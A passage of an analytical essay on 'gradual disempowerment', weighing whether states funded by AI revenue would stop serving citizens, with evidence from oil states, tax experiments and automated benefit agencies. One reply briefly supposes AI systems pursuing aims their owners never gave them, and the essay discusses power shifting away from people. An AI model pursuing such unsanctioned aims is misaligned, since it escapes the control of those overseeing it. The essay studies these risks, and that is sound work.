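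(1 − *α*)/(1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)),

where *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and *ε* reflects how much the taxable labour base responds to tax. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of the American economy at about 60%, where it has stayed for over a century, so *α* is about 0.4. If *ε* is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the maximum is 46%. If *α* rose to 0.9, it would be under 10%.

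Irwin and colleagues want governments to add a surcharge to the price of using AI. That could protect the budget, but it would do little for citizens' leverage, since the money would come from AI use and not from their work. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that if the state taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, people rely on the state more and it relies on them less. A much larger share of the population would also become captive users of a benefits agency.

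One objection to putting so much weight on states' dependence on their citizens is that states already look after many people who pay little tax and do no paid work. Pensioners in rich democracies, for example, often do well out of the state. Votes, law and habit must account for some of that. Defenders of the argument could answer that workers support pensions because they expect to draw one, and that this would change if few people worked.

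A state's dependence on its people also protects the population as a whole better than it protects individuals. The Australian and Dutch governments needed taxpayers as much as any other government when they pursued hundreds of thousands of people for money they did not owe. A state that needs a healthy workforce has a reason to run hospitals, but much less reason to make sure one claimant's payment is correct in a given month.

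### Replies to the argument

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts that states may lose the incentive to serve citizens whose work has no economic value, but he disputes that everyone would lose power. Unless the AI systems pursue aims that their owners never gave them, he expects control to pass to a fairly small number of officials, executives and owners of capital, who would have strong reasons to keep it. Whether a few people or no one holds power matters greatly for humanity, but hardly at all for a claimant contesting a wrong decision, who would get no answer in either case.

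Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, perhaps with the help of powerful AI. This is the weakest part of his reply, since it assumes that signs of trouble will still reach people willing to act on them. In the model, an agency whose correction rate has collapsed takes six to seven years to get halfway to its new level, and its repair count improves for nearly all that time.

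His most practical suggestion is to give everyone an AI that represents their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues had recommended something similar, but in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit says he thinks it would help but would not be the solution. He also objects that economic remedies in general ignore where people's preferences come from. The flood of AI-written complaints suggests another limit, which is that making it easier for people to speak up doesn't give officials a new reason to listen.

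Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument on sociological grounds, saying that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would watch their influence disappear without organising against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier generations. He also doubts that the change would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions.

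In the model's terms, Jedlička argues that *c* will rise as the harm grows. That is plausible for job losses, which are visible and affect many people at once, but less plausible for faults like the one in Michigan, where people learned of their debts one by one. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that surveillance will make protest harder, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

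### The comparison with oil states

No government yet gets most of its income from AI, so the argument relies on the example of governments that get most of theirs from oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government depends more on income such as oil revenue than on taxing its people. The claim is that because these governments don't need their citizens' money, they don't have to offer them a say in return.

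Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this to AI at length. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and its owners still need people to pump and guard it. They also suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The comparison with oil would start to apply if AI companies supplied a share close to those oil shares.

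Oil income has not had the same result everywhere. Irwin and colleagues are wrong that most citizens of Oman live in abject poverty, a claim they also make about Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who fear revolt spend on welfare. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect anyone from a state with advanced AI, because the state could spot a revolt early.

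Political scientists have long argued about whether oil does any political damage. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. But oil states differ from others in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to remove those differences by comparing each country with itself, using records going back to 1800, and found no such tendency.

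Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly held back democracy since about 1980. In between, governments of developing countries had taken over oil income that foreign companies used to keep. Using better data on public finances, Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018) reached a compatible result in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*. They linked the damage to democracy to changes in where governments got their revenue, not to the amount of resource income in the economy.

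These two studies support the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues rely on, since the results depended on who received the money. They also suggest that it applies only where the government receives substantial AI revenue. A country whose citizens buy AI from foreign companies would lose income tax without gaining much AI revenue, so its government would be poorer and still unable to ignore its taxpayers.

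Most of this research is about why dictatorships survive, not whether democracies stop listening to their citizens. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it remains one. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine take little comfort from this result because few states are as well run as Norway was. It is still the most relevant finding for a tax office in an established democracy.

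Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, tested the link between tax and voice directly with an experiment in Kananga, Democratic Republic of Congo. A campaign collected property tax in some of 356 neighbourhoods, chosen at random. The share of people who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Political participation, such as attending a town hall meeting or submitting an evaluation of the government, rose by about five percentage points, or 31%, from an implied starting level of about 16%.

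People spoke up more when the state tried to tax them, although only about one in nine paid. The experiment didn't test whether the government listened. It also added a tax, whereas AI would remove one, and people who have had a say for generations may not give it up when their taxes fall. The ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, notes that most residents had never faced this tax before and that the effect may fade as they get used to it.

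### What anyone has measured over time

Direct evidence on drift would need two long records from the same automated agency, one of its complaints and one of its true errors. Most available records cover only complaints, like those of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or only a few years, like Cook County's appeals. The experiment by Wuttke and colleagues on people's sense of control measured attitudes at only one point in time, so it could not test their prediction that public support would decline as automation advanced.

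The closest thing to a long record of errors is the American audit of refused unemployment claims, which found error rates in 2020 close to those in its 1990s pilot. This is some evidence against steady decline, but two data points are too few to establish a trend, and the audits can't detect a bad rule.

The same records could support a much better test, because states have replaced their unemployment computer systems at different times and the audits use one method throughout. An analyst could pool a state's samples from the five years before a new system and the five years after it, which would give 750 refusals of each kind in each period. With an error rate of 15%, this comparison would detect a change of about four percentage points in one state, or little more than one point in ten states combined.

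Some effects outlast the system that caused them, as lower Medicaid enrolment did in Indiana's automated counties. A fault may therefore keep doing harm after officials correct it, and the model does not include this harm.

The known cases can't show how long a typical fault lasts, because they are the ones that became scandals. They exclude small faults that staff repaired in a week and any faults that are still ongoing.

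Agencies could fill this gap from their own files. Software teams normally keep a history of every change to their code, so they can often date the start of a fault as well as its repair. In the model, the faults that officials repair are two years old on average before the correction rate drops, 3.7 years old five years after the drop, and 5.4 years old after ten. This average keeps rising while the number of repairs seems to recover, so it would warn managers of a problem they could miss by counting repairs. It would cover only recognised faults, however, so an agency that regards the calendar-month rule as correct would never log it.
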